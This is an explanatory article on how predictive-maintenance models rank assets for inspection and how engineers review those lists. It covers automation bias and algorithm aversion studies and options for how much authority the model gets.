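# Human oversight of model-ranked maintenance inspection lists

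## How a model produces an inspection list

Predictive maintenance is the use of data about equipment to estimate when it will fail, so that crews can inspect or repair it beforehand. Operators of water mains, power lines, aircraft and factory machinery use it because they own far more equipment than their crews can inspect in a year. The result is often a ranked inspection list. A statistical model scores the operator's assets, such as pipes, poles, pumps or transformers, and the next inspections are taken from the top of the ranking. An engineer reviews the list and is responsible for it. The engineer's scope for judgement depends partly on how the list is made, because other people decide much of its content before the engineer sees it.

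Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, contrast predictive maintenance with reactive maintenance, which repairs equipment after it fails, and with preventive maintenance, which services or replaces everything at fixed intervals. Those intervals are based on averages over a whole population of equipment, so crews end up replacing parts with years of life left. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) notes that preventive schedules often lead to unnecessary work. Prescriptive maintenance uses software to recommend repairs as well as forecast failures, but Orošnjak, Saretzky and Kedziora (2025), in *Prescriptive Maintenance*, found its adoption still limited.

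Pashami and colleagues also distinguish between anomalies, faults and failures, which people tend to confuse. An anomaly is any marked departure from normal running, a fault is an unacceptable departure, and a failure is a fault that permanently stops the equipment from doing its job. Inspectors want to find a fault before it becomes a failure, and they usually call a fault they can find on site a defect.

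### From records to a score

Hamilton and Ali (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)*, divide predictive maintenance into five stages: collecting data, condensing them into health indicators, detecting when equipment is no longer running healthily, forecasting its remaining life, and deciding what to do. The data come from vibration and acoustic sensors, thermometers, maintenance databases and event logs. Records of equipment running to failure are scarce because operators repair most equipment before it fails.

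Buried water pipes have few sensors, so an inspection list for them has to come mostly from records. Syracuse, New York, where water mains broke about 200 times a year, is a well-documented but older case. *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk* (2018) describes a model that Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues built to rank the city's blocks for pipe replacement. A model produces an inspection list in the same way.

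The researchers started with about 10,000 rows of work orders from 2004 to 2015 and matched each reported break to a pipe. They added maps of the water system, soil data, property tax records and century-old field notebooks. The pipe records were divided into segments between hydrants and valves, but the city replaces mains a whole block at a time, so the researchers ranked blocks. The model had to predict whether a main on each block would break within three years. Its inputs were the pipe's age, diameter and material, the soil type, the pressure zone, and the number of earlier breaks on the block and nearby. The method that worked best was gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers trained the model on earlier years and tested it on the three years that followed.

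The model gives each block one number. The 900 block of East Hampton Avenue scored 81, for example, and the 400 block of Smith Street scored 78. Other models estimate remaining life instead of a probability, and the shortest estimate goes at the top of the list.

### The cut-off and the work order

The budget determines the cut-off, the rank below which no work is done in a given cycle, because the ranking itself has no natural end. Syracuse has 5,263 blocks and could replace the mains on 52 of them every three years, so its cut-off was rank 52. The block ranked 53rd may be almost as likely to have a main break as the block ranked 52nd.

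Two measures describe how well a list does at its cut-off. Yield (precision) is the share of inspected assets in which a defect is found. Coverage (recall) is the share of all existing defects that lie above the cut-off. In the Syracuse test, with breaks standing in for defects, 32 of the top 52 blocks had a break, a yield of 62%. Coverage was 7%. Even a perfect list of 52 could have covered only 11%, because about 9% of blocks, or roughly 470, have a break in any three years. Coverage rises when the cut-off is further down the list. For another water network, *Utilizing machine learning to prevent water main breaks* (2020) reports that inspecting the top 10% of pipes would have caught more than 30% of the bursts.

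Yield should also be compared with that of simpler ways of choosing blocks. Choosing 52 Syracuse blocks at random gave a yield of 8%, choosing those with the oldest pipes gave 10%, and choosing by the number of past breaks gave 48%. The model therefore beat the best simple method by about seven blocks in 52, a useful gain but much smaller than the comparison with chance suggests.

Several people produce the list and act on it. The model owner, often a data team, chooses what the model predicts, and maintains and reruns the model. The reviewing engineer checks the ranking against what the organisation knows about its assets and can override it by adding, removing, promoting or deferring assets. The planner turns the approved list into work orders, which formally instruct a crew to inspect or repair an asset. The crew inspects the asset and records its findings, which become data for the next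 list. Even where software issues work orders automatically, somebody has chosen the score that triggers them.

Planners rarely visit assets in strict order of rank. Pashami and colleagues give the example of a wind turbine repair, which has to wait for the spare part, transport, staff and weather. In New York, the power company Con Edison could use models to schedule manhole inspections and repairs. *On Combining Machine Learning with Decision Making* (2011) lists the models' inputs, which include the number of cables entering each manhole and the manhole's involvement in past events. Repair crews also need a sensible route, and *Machine Learning with Operational Costs* (2011) describes a method, tried on manholes in the Bronx, that lets the cost of the route influence the model itself. The routes became much more practical, but a reviewing engineer would want to know that a manhole's low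 score might partly reflect an awkward location.

### Ranking by probability and ranking by risk

The simplest risk score, the number that the model sorts by, is the probability of failure. Many operators instead multiply that probability by the consequence of failure, usually in money, and sort by the product. The choice between the two scores can reverse the order of a list.

The order of an inspection list can depend on whether assets are ranked by probability of failure or by probability times consequence. In an invented example, one asset has a 10% chance of failing this year, and its failure would cost 20,000 euros. Another has a 1% chance of failing, and its failure would cost 500,000 euros. The first ranks higher by probability alone, but the second ranks higher by probability times consequence, because its score is 0.01 × 500,000 = 5,000 and the first asset's is 0.10 × 20,000 = 2,000.

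Both orders are reasonable. Sorting by probability tends to find more defects per day of crew time, while sorting by risk sends the crew where the expected loss is greatest. A risk ranking will therefore often have a lower yield than a probability ranking from the same model, and an engineer who judges it by yield alone will underrate it.

Ranking by risk also requires more accurate inputs than ranking by probability, for which a model only has to get the order right. When probability is multiplied by the cost of failure, the sizes of both numbers matter too. If the second asset's failure would really cost less than 200,000 euros, the first goes back on top. Kumar and colleagues checked whether their predicted probabilities matched the observed frequency of breaks. They did at the low end, but the model underestimated the frequency in the highest band, which held only six samples. The blocks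 in that band are at the very top of the list, and their predicted probabilities had the least evidence behind them.

PG&E, the Californian power company, scores wildfire risk on its distribution lines by combining the probability that a fire starts at a given place in a season with the likely consequence there. It ranks 11,800 circuit segments by risk per mile of overhead line to identify the riskiest. Dividing by length is another choice that affects the ranking, because a long segment with high total risk can rank below a short one with more risk per mile.

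An expected consequence averages many small fires with a few enormous ones, so two circuits with the same average can have very different worst cases. The Wildfire Safety Advisory Board's *Consideration of Extremes in Utility Risk Models* (2026), a staff draft for California's energy safety regulator, recommends that utilities compare their circuit rankings by expected values with rankings by maximum or tail values, meaning the worst outcomes. An engineer could then see which circuits' ranks depend on the choice of score. The comparison wouldn't settle which order is right, because the fire-spread models that utilities most often use rely on equations from laboratory data at lower wind speeds, and the Board advises caution with their results for extreme fires.

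### Judgements already inside the list

Someone has to decide which failures count. In Syracuse, a hairline crack from winter cold and the collapse of a whole street were both labeled "Main Break/Leak", so the model could not rank one above the other. *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), which uses synthetic data on 10,000 machines, leaves out 19 "random" failures on the grounds that no sensor reading could predict them. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but unpredictable failures still happen on a real network, and a list built this way gives no warning of them.

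The Energy Networks Association's *DNO Common Network Asset Indices Methodology V3.0* (2026) is a consultation draft on how Britain's electricity distribution companies should report to the regulator the risk they remove by replacing and refurbishing assets. It uses the same product of probability and consequence, though it isn't designed to produce inspection lists. It counts only failures that result from the asset's own condition and excludes those that third parties cause, so a cable beside a building site doesn't score higher because an excavator might hit it.

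The British scheme measures the consequence of a failure in pounds, as the sum of repair cost, safety, environmental harm and loss of supply. The safety part includes a multiplier of 6.25, which the companies chose to reflect the high-risk nature of their industry. The Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, does not mandate a value and suggests only that it is unlikely to exceed 10. With the 6.25 multiplier, the reference cost of a failure is £56,243 for a conventional 6.6/11 kV overhead conductor and £36,297 for a 20 kV secondary circuit breaker. With a multiplier of 1, the costs would be about £27,600 and £32,200. At equal probability of failure, the conductor therefore outranks the breaker only because of the multiplier. The choice of 6.25 is defensible, but it is a decision about how to value injury, and an engineer who sees only the final score cannot see that decision.

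The Syracuse map files recorded age, diameter and material for only 2% of the pipes. For most of the rest, the researchers used the year a house on the block first appeared in the tax records as the year of the pipe, and assumed cast iron before 1920 and ductile iron after 1960. These guesses are sensible, but they mean that "pipe age" on such a list is often the age of a house. Better records do help. PG&E attributes better performance in the fourth version of its failure and ignition models to improved data on assets, event locations and event causes.

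When nobody has inspected an asset recently, the model tends to use its age to estimate its condition. The British scheme scores health from 0.5 (as good as new) to 10. Its existing version caps scores based on age alone at 5.5, where failure is about twice as likely as for new equipment. The Energy Networks Association's *DNO CNAIM V3.0 Methodology Changes Explained* (2026) proposes raising that cap to 8 for batteries, pole-line conductors and some switchgear, because companies have little condition data on them. A score of 8 falls in the worst of the scheme's five health bands, so a conductor could be placed in that band without anyone having examined it.

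### An invented network

In a hypothetical network of 2,000 assets, 40 have a defect that an inspection would find. Crews can inspect 100 assets this cycle, so the cut-off is rank 100. The model's top 100 include 24 of the defective assets, and the other 16 rank below the cut-off.

| Invented network | Assets | Findable defects | Defects per 100 assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 100 | 24 | 24 |
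| Below the cut-off | 1,900 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Whole network | 2,000 | 40 | 2 |

The list's yield is 24 out of 100, or 24%, and its coverage is 24 out of 40, or 60%. A hundred random inspections would find about two defects, so the list does roughly twelve times as well as chance and is clearly worth using. It still misses 16 defects, and a crew picking at random among the remaining 1,900 would need about 119 inspections for each one it found. We know that 16 were missed only because the network is invented. A real operator would see the 24 defects and 76 clean inspections, but would have no results from below rank 100.

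An engineer can trust such a list too much or too little. Automation bias is giving an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants and checking it too little, as when the engineer approves all 100 assets without opening a file. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, the asset at rank 12 is listed because the database still shows a part that a crew replaced last month, and the engineer sends a crew even though the replacement report is in the file. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a technician has reported a strange noise from the asset at rank 640, one of the 16, and the engineer does not follow up on the report because the asset is not on the list.

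Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a model's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Experiments are needed to establish how readily engineers fall into either fault, but aversion is understandably tempting when crews find nothing on 76 of every 100 visits. An engineer who has read 76 clean reports may well conclude that the model is useless and choose the next 100 assets from experience. Crews would then find ten defects instead of the 24 they would have found using the list.

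## When engineers defer to the list and when they disregard it

Psychologists have measured excessive deference to automated advice since the 1990s, mostly in simulated control rooms, cockpits and hospitals. Evidence that people defer too little comes partly from the same experiments and partly from interviews in the maintenance industry. Experiments with working maintenance engineers seem to be very rare. The main studies of deference also tested single pieces of advice, such as a diagnosis or an estimate, so applying their findings to a list of 100 assets requires some inference.

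### Why checking declines

In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained automation bias and complacency largely by how people divide their attention between tasks. Complacency is the neglect of checking that sets in when a system usually works. Checking a reliable system rarely turns anything up, while other tasks visibly suffer from neglect, so people gradually shift their attention to those tasks. An engineer reviewing the list might also have to deal with overdue work orders, calls from crews and a budget meeting.

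Skipping a check usually does no harm because the system is probably right, so the engineer skips the next one more readily. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as a feedback loop in which correct advice raises trust and trust reduces checking. The more reliable the system is, the less often an error interrupts this habit.

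The 2010 review concluded that experts are affected as well as novices, which makes sense if the problem is attention. Expertise helps an engineer interpret a vibration record only if the engineer has taken it in. Manzey and colleagues cite two studies of pilots. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid for dealing with in-flight icing. Pilots made more correct decisions with the aid than without it when its information was right, but fewer when it was wrong, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. In a 2007 simulator study, pilots looked at the display showing their flight management system's mode and still made errors about the mode.

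According to the review, practice and instructions don't remove the problem either. Seeing the system fail may help more, and Manzey and colleagues tested this directly.

### Two experiments with an automated aid

Manzey and colleagues trained engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system mostly ran itself, but when a fault occurred, such as a stuck valve or a broken sensor, participants had to identify the cause and order the right repair. Meanwhile, they had to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. An automated aid offered a diagnosis for each fault. Participants could check most diagnoses by opening two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds.

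The first experiment had 56 participants in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. Another had an aid that only diagnosed faults, a third had one that also listed recommended actions, and the fourth had one that also carried out those actions once the participant confirmed them. The researchers told participants that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row and got the next one wrong.

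Of the 42 participants with an aid, 18 (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis of a fault that 13 of the 14 participants without an aid diagnosed correctly. Participants with an aid diagnosed nearly all the other faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those without one, so the aid was still useful overall. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis was 43% with the aid that only diagnosed faults, 50% with the aid that also recommended actions and 36% with the aid that carried them out. With 14 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, so leaving more of the work to people did not clearly protect them from following a wrong diagnosis.

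Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Participants who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, but these eleven spent no longer on each reading than usual. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The finding suggests that an operator can't rely on a log of which asset files an engineer opened, since an engineer may open a file and take in little of it.

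The second experiment tested whether people are more careful after they have seen the aid fail. Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the aid that carried out the actions. Half saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many participants followed that final diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
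|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Participants who had seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow its final, wrong diagnosis, a statistically significant difference. Nearly all of that difference comes from the short sessions. In the long sessions, where the wrong diagnosis came after 20 correct ones, three participants who had not seen a failure followed it, as did two who had. These groups are too small to show whether the effect of seeing a failure fades. Manzey and colleagues think that it lasts, because participants in the long sessions who had seen a failure opened 97% of the necessary readings throughout, against 92% for the others. But the long sessions took about two hours, far less than an inspection cycle, which can last a year.

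The table also shows that participants who had seen 20 correct diagnoses followed the wrong one no more often than those who had seen five, which gives little support to the idea that deference builds gradually. Many people may defer from the start to an aid they have been told is reliable, so an operator shouldn't assume that engineers will be careful with a new list and grow careless later.

Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation immediately after the final decision and asked participants what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Three of those four reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the wrong diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. Only one participant knew about the contradictory evidence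 and followed the aid anyway, so participants seem to have rarely chosen the aid over the evidence deliberately.

The error rates vary too much to use as forecasts. In the first experiment, 43% of participants followed the first wrong diagnosis they saw, compared with 20% in the second. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, which Manzey and colleagues review, found rates from 21% to 75%.

### Pathologists with an AI estimate

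The more recent *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, 15 of whom had more than 15 years' experience in the field. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated it again for the same images with an AI estimate and some explanation of it on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

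With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert followed the AI from the correct side to the wrong one, and in 29 an expert followed it from the wrong side to the correct one.

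Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies. The 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate understates how often experts deferred to the AI when it could have misled them. The 7% also isn't comparable with the 43% in Manzey's first experiment, which is the share of people who followed one wrong diagnosis.

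The threshold result matters for inspection lists because they also have a cut-off, which determines whether a crew visits an asset. The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, but when they followed it across the 25% line, they were wrong more often than right (38 times versus 29). That difference is small enough to be chance, but better average estimates still don't guarantee better decisions at a threshold.

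Experts followed the AI to the wrong side equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 estimates each. But the limit seemed to make these errors larger. In those cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been shown. A common measure is the weight of advice:

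weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI estimates 40% and the expert settles on 30%. The expert has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related measure, which divides the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. It averaged 0.48 without the time limit and 0.54 with it. The measure lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't account for direction. If the expert had moved away from the AI's estimate, from 20% to 10%, the score would still be 0.25. A separate regression, which accounts for direction, gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's.

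The design makes these weights hard to interpret. Every expert made the unaided estimates first, and no group repeated the task without the AI. Tumour cell estimates are known to vary a lot between experts, and the same expert may also give a different estimate on a second look at an image. Some of the 38 reversals might therefore have happened without any advice. A second look could also bring an expert closer to the truth, and so closer to the AI where the AI was right. But Rosbach and colleagues found that experts moved towards the AI, though less strongly, even when its estimate was worse than their own, which a second look explains less well.

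More experienced experts relied on the AI less, but even the most experienced still relied on it a good deal. On the 0-to-1 measure, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, so the most experienced group scored about 0.18 lower than the least experienced with the same confidence ratings. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when using the AI relied on it more. An engineer's confidence in a list after reading it may therefore reflect the list's influence as much as independent judgement.

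### What carries over to a list reviewed over days

Studies across fields fairly consistently find that people make more errors when a system gives them wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's 2017 meta-analysis of medical studies, which found that wrong advice from a decision support system made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. Engineers are probably affected too, but how strongly is much less certain, because reviewing an inspection list differs from these experiments in several ways.

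The most obvious difference is that a pilot has seconds or minutes, while an engineer reviewing a list can request records, phone the crew that last visited an asset or leave a doubtful case until the next day. These options should reduce errors if the engineer uses them. But an engineer who reviews 100 assets in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, and for many operators the review is one duty among several. Automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and Rosbach and colleagues mention the difficulty of verifying the advice as a possible cause.

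Manzey's first experiment supports that explanation. Participants completed about 98% of the necessary checks when a check took two readings, and 91% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Participants whose aid carried out the actions were especially likely to skip the interventions. To check a ranked asset, an engineer may have to find a paper report, compare two databases or send someone to look. These checks take much longer than opening a reading, so engineers probably skip more of them.

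Feedback is also much slower for engineers than it was in the simulation. Participants in the simulation knew within minutes that they had ordered the wrong repair, because the warning light stayed red. An engineer who approves a list may wait months for inspection results and may never get any for assets below the cut-off. Seeing failures may make people more careful, but engineers will see few failures involving those assets.

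Engineers may check more carefully than some study participants did because they have more at stake. The students received 70 euros and had no professional responsibility for a real system. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have worked less diligently online than in daily practice. An engineer who has to justify a missed defect has a stronger reason to check, although the pilots in the icing study were professionals too.

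### Why maintenance staff reject advice

Maintenance researchers have focused more on advice that people ignore. In *Predictive maintenance for industry 5.0*, Van Oudenhoven, Van de Calseyde and colleagues (2022) start from repeated findings that maintenance decision-makers often reject advice from predictive systems. They reviewed research on how people accept new systems at work, used it to derive ten propositions about predictive maintenance decisions, and checked the relevance of each in interviews with six experts from universities and industry.

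They concluded that four factors help adoption. Decision-makers need to trust the model and the people who made it, have some control over the decision, and have enough mental capacity to deal with the advice. The organisation also has to give the decision to the right people. All four could be missing if a data team that the engineer has never met sends an inspection list that the engineer can't change, in a week when there is no time to study it, for assets that another department knows better.

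These factors are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from related fields and six interviews. It doesn't show how often engineers reject a list or how much each factor matters. A high rejection rate would not by itself prove algorithm aversion. In the invented network, for example, the engineer rightly removes the asset at rank 12 because a crew has already replaced the part. Telling mistaken rejections from justified ones requires inspection results for both the model's choices and the engineer's.

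Limited mental capacity may play a part in both faults. To save effort, an engineer with too little time might approve the whole list unread, or might set it aside because the old method is quicker. The choice may depend on what the organisation makes easiest. If unreviewed lists turn into work orders automatically, an overloaded engineer will seem to be deferring to the list, but if each asset has to be entered by hand, the same engineer will seem to be rejecting it.

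Follow-up work studies the decision-makers themselves. In *Behavioral Maintenance Management*, Van Oudenhoven describes interviews about when and why they accept or reject advanced models. The interviews took place at a private company, where only planners make planning decisions, and a public one, where technicians can make them too. He also plans experiments that vary how much control people have and how a system phrases its advice, first online and then, if possible, with industry partners. Experiments with industry partners could measure how often people accept or reject a model's advice, which the interviews cannot. *Performance, cost, and risk*, from PrimaVera, the research consortium behind this work, lists a 2025 study of employees' views of their work before and after predictive maintenance was introduced. Those views can explain resistance, but measuring how often that resistance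 is mistaken would also require inspection results.

The experiments on deference also offer some evidence about rejection. Rosbach and colleagues describe their pathologists as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. The pathologists followed the AI across the 25% line in only 67 of 560 estimates, although they and the AI presumably agreed in many of the others. They gave the AI considerable weight in their estimates but seldom reversed a decision because of it.

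Other research that Rosbach and colleagues cite doesn't show that people generally distrust algorithms. People typically move their estimates about 30% of the way towards advice, though moving about halfway would often be sensible. In one set of studies they moved about 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice, and in another, general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved about 54%. Aversion to algorithms is probably more a reaction to particular experiences than a fixed attitude to software.

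### Clean inspections and false alerts

One such experience is seeing the system make a mistake. In Manzey's second experiment, participants' trust fell sharply after a single wrong diagnosis, and it took about 20 correct ones to make up for it. Participants checked more and made fewer errors, but they kept using the aid. Trust can therefore fall sharply without producing algorithm aversion.

Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (October 2026) reports that aircraft maintenance companies are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. A system that raises fewer alerts to avoid false ones will usually miss more faults.

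People can mistake ordinary results from a ranked list for false alerts. A rank indicates only that an asset has a higher score than the assets below it, not that something is wrong with it, as an alert would. In the invented network, 76 of the 100 inspections find nothing even though the list is a good one. If crews visit the 100 assets in random order, there is a more than 80% chance that they will have ten clean inspections in a row at some point. A good list normally produces a run like that, but to crews it feels like proof that the model has stopped working.

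If crews count every clean inspection as an error, they will see about three errors for each success. If trust needs about 20 successes to recover from one error, it would then keep falling however good the list was. This extrapolates a long way from students using a diagnostic aid, but it suggests that operators should tell crews what yield to expect before they start. Engineers also need a record of the old method's yield to know whether that method would produce even more clean inspections.

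### What is particular to a ranking

The order of a list determines where the engineer starts and may also determine where they stop checking carefully. If the engineer has eight hours for the 100 assets and spends ten minutes on each of the first 30, the other 70 get about two and a half minutes each. Assets near the cut-off then get the least attention, even though they are the ones a modest correction could move onto or off the list.

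This pattern is an inference. Rosbach and colleagues varied the order of their images to keep it from distorting the results, so their experiment can't show the effect of a ranking. In Manzey's first experiment, participants gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not strictly necessary. A tired engineer near the end of a list might also skip such readings. An operator could test this by placing the same assets at different positions in copies of a list and comparing how carefully engineers review them.

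The list's cut-off has a stronger effect than its order, because most engineers will never look at the assets below the cut-off. In the invented network, there are 1,900 of these. Spending one minute on each would take almost 32 hours, so it is reasonable for the engineer not to try. But this mostly limits the engineer's authority to the 100 assets the model has already selected.

Even an engineer who looks below the cut-off may give the model's rank too much weight. Suppose crews visit only the top 100 assets, and the engineer averages their own ranking with the model's. An asset that the engineer ranks 1st and the model ranks 300th ends up at about 150th, so no crew visits it. No asset that the model ranks below 199th can reach the top 100, even if the engineer ranks it first. People don't literally average ranks, but a compromise that would be sensible for an estimate can have the same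 result as complete deference when the decision is whether to inspect.

When an asset is not on the list, the engineer also has no recommendation to disagree with. Participants in Manzey's experiments heard an alarm when there was a fault and received a diagnosis from the aid, which they could test against the readings. The pathologists saw every image as well as the AI's estimate for it. In the invented network, a technician has reported a strange noise from the asset at rank 640, but the engineer receives no alarm or recommendation for it. The engineer will notice the omission only by starting from the technician's report and asking why the asset is missing.

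Both studies measured only commission errors, so they do not show how often engineers make omission errors when they review an inspection list, even though such a list leaves out most of an operator's assets.

Distrust of the model doesn't solve this problem, because a sceptical engineer will question the assets on the list. If the engineer in the invented network strikes out 20 of the 100 assets at random, the crews will miss about five of the 24 defects they would have found. Filling those 20 places with random assets from below the cut-off would recover less than one defect on average.

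## Deciding what the model may settle and what the engineer must settle

An engineer can strike an asset off the list only if the operator lets somebody intervene before the crews leave. Operators can arrange this in four main ways, which differ most in what happens when the engineer does nothing.

### Four arrangements

If the operator treats the list as information, the engineer draws up the inspection programme, using the ranking alongside crew reports, test results and local knowledge. Under a sign-off arrangement, the top of the list is the programme by default, but no work order goes out until the engineer approves it. Under a veto arrangement, the software issues the work orders on a set date unless the engineer stops them. With automatic issue, work orders go out without review. The engineer can set the rules in advance and study the results afterwards, but has no say in individual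 cases.

| Arrangement | Who or what selects the assets | If the engineer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The engineer | There is no programme |
| Sign-off | The model, subject to the engineer's changes | No work orders go out |
| Veto | The model, except for assets the engineer stops | All work orders go out |
| Automatic issue | The model, within rules set in advance | All work orders go out |

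Suppose the engineer in the invented network is ill the week the list arrives. Under sign-off, all 100 inspections are delayed, and the 24 defects they would find go unnoticed for longer. Under a veto, all 100 go ahead, including a useless visit to the asset at rank 12, whose part a crew has already replaced. One wasted visit is probably the smaller loss. But under a veto the operator can't tell afterwards whether the engineer agreed with the list or never opened it, because both leave the same record. A signature would give the operator some evidence that the engineer checked the list, though only weak evidence, since people can sign without reading.

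A veto also can't add visits. The engineer can use it to cancel the visit to the asset at rank 12, but not to send a crew to the asset at rank 640, where a technician has reported a strange noise. Sign-off has a similar gap if the engineer receives only the top 100 assets, because the other 1,900 then get no inspection this cycle based on the model's ranking alone. For those assets, the operator is in effect using automatic issue, even if its procedures call it sign-off.

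### How far the products go

Software vendors increasingly offer automatic issue for at least part of the work. IBM's *What is Prescriptive Maintenance?* describes a process that recommends maintenance tasks and ends by automating them. IBM's *AI Asset Management* advertises the latest version of Maximo, the company's maintenance software, as a way to automate actions and coordinate approvals. Gribbins (2026), in *The Fleet Shop Gets an AI Assistant*, describes a product for vehicle fleets that drafts work orders and approves routine work within limits the fleet sets. The product therefore combines two arrangements, and the fleet's managers set the boundary between them.

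Many manufacturers already collect data for predictive maintenance. Veerappan (2026) argues in *From Sensor Alert To Work Order* that having a maintenance system automatically turn alerts into work orders is what helps them prevent downtime.

Issuing inspections automatically suits sensor alerts better than ranked lists. An alert means that one machine's reading has crossed a threshold, which may be reason enough to send someone. An asset at rank 90 has only scored higher than the assets below it, and inspecting it uses a visit that could have gone to another asset.

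In *Integrating AI-Powered Prescriptive Maintenance With CMMS, EAM And ERP Systems*, Maldeniya (2026) advises manufacturers to start with draft recommendations and draft work orders, and to automate more only after validating the controls and risks. Maldeniya also distinguishes between a repair's technical suitability and its current feasibility. A model may correctly flag a pump for repair but lack the data showing that the spare part is out of stock.

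Research on prescriptive maintenance offers little help to the operator of a pipe or power network. Orošnjak and colleagues reviewed 61 studies published between 2013 and 2024 and deliberately excluded infrastructure such as railway tracks, pipelines and bridges. Even in industry, they found that systems have difficulty exchanging data that they all interpret the same way, optimising decisions in real time and working at larger scale. An operator of buried pipes can expect the same problems and will have fewer sensors to work with.

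### Grounds for choosing an arrangement

Who decides should depend mostly on what could happen if a fault is missed. When a small water pipe in a field bursts, the operator loses water and pays for a repair, but a leak from a gas main beside a school may kill people. An operator could reasonably use the model's ranking alone to choose which field pipes to inspect, and require an engineer to consider every gas main near a school, including those with low scores.

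Whether an engineer must approve an inspection should also depend on how easily it can be undone. The planner can cancel an order until the crew leaves, and an unnecessary visit usually wastes only the crew's time. Some inspections are harder to undo because they require shutting down a line or dismantling a machine. Opening healthy equipment can also create a fault, because maintenance staff make mistakes. An engineer should therefore approve intrusive inspections individually, even where routine visual checks go out automatically.

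Urgency is a good reason for automatic action when a bearing is overheating and might fail within the hour, but a poor reason to issue an annual inspection list without review, because a few days' delay rarely matters. A better reason to issue some inspections automatically is to give the engineer more time to review the others. If 60 of the 100 inspections in the invented network were routine visual checks that could go out automatically, an engineer with one eight-hour day would have 12 minutes for each of the remaining 40 assets instead of less than five.

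This reasoning leads to different arrangements for different assets on the same list. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) makes a more general case for this approach. Tan argues that human review of every AI contribution, though conservative, doesn't settle what the reviewer has to check or against what standard. Tan proposes deciding for each unit of work whether AI takes part, what would justify accepting its output, and what happens when the evidence isn't good enough. On an inspection list, a unit could be a class of assets together with a type of inspection.

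The uncertainty of the model is another obvious ground for choosing, and the best-known proposal for maintenance relies on it almost entirely.

### McDonnell's framework

Prognostics and health management (PHM) means detecting faults, diagnosing them and predicting failures. In *Designing for Human-Centred Decision Support Systems in PHM* (2014), McDonnell, Balfe and colleagues proposed giving people more say in maintenance decisions as a PHM model becomes less reliable. They adapted their five-band scheme from a scale of pilot control that Charles Billings developed for NASA.

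| Model reliability | What the model supplies | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | Nothing worth relying on | Repair equipment on a schedule or after failure |
| 70–80% | Data on the equipment's condition | Interpret the data alongside scheduled maintenance |
| 80–90% | A recommendation with supporting information | Make the final decision |
| 90–99% | A decision | Confirm it, and look up more information if they want it |
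| Above 99% | Instructions that go straight to the maintenance team | Take no part in the decision |

Designers estimate the reliability after the model is built and before they design the engineers' screens. The 70% boundary comes from two 2007 reviews, which found that people largely stop using diagnostic aids below that level. McDonnell and colleagues offer the other boundaries as a guide. They call the whole scheme notional and had not tested it.

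The framework is right that engineers need more background information when a model is often wrong. It is also right that engineers know things no model includes, such as when a busy plant can stop without serious disruption.

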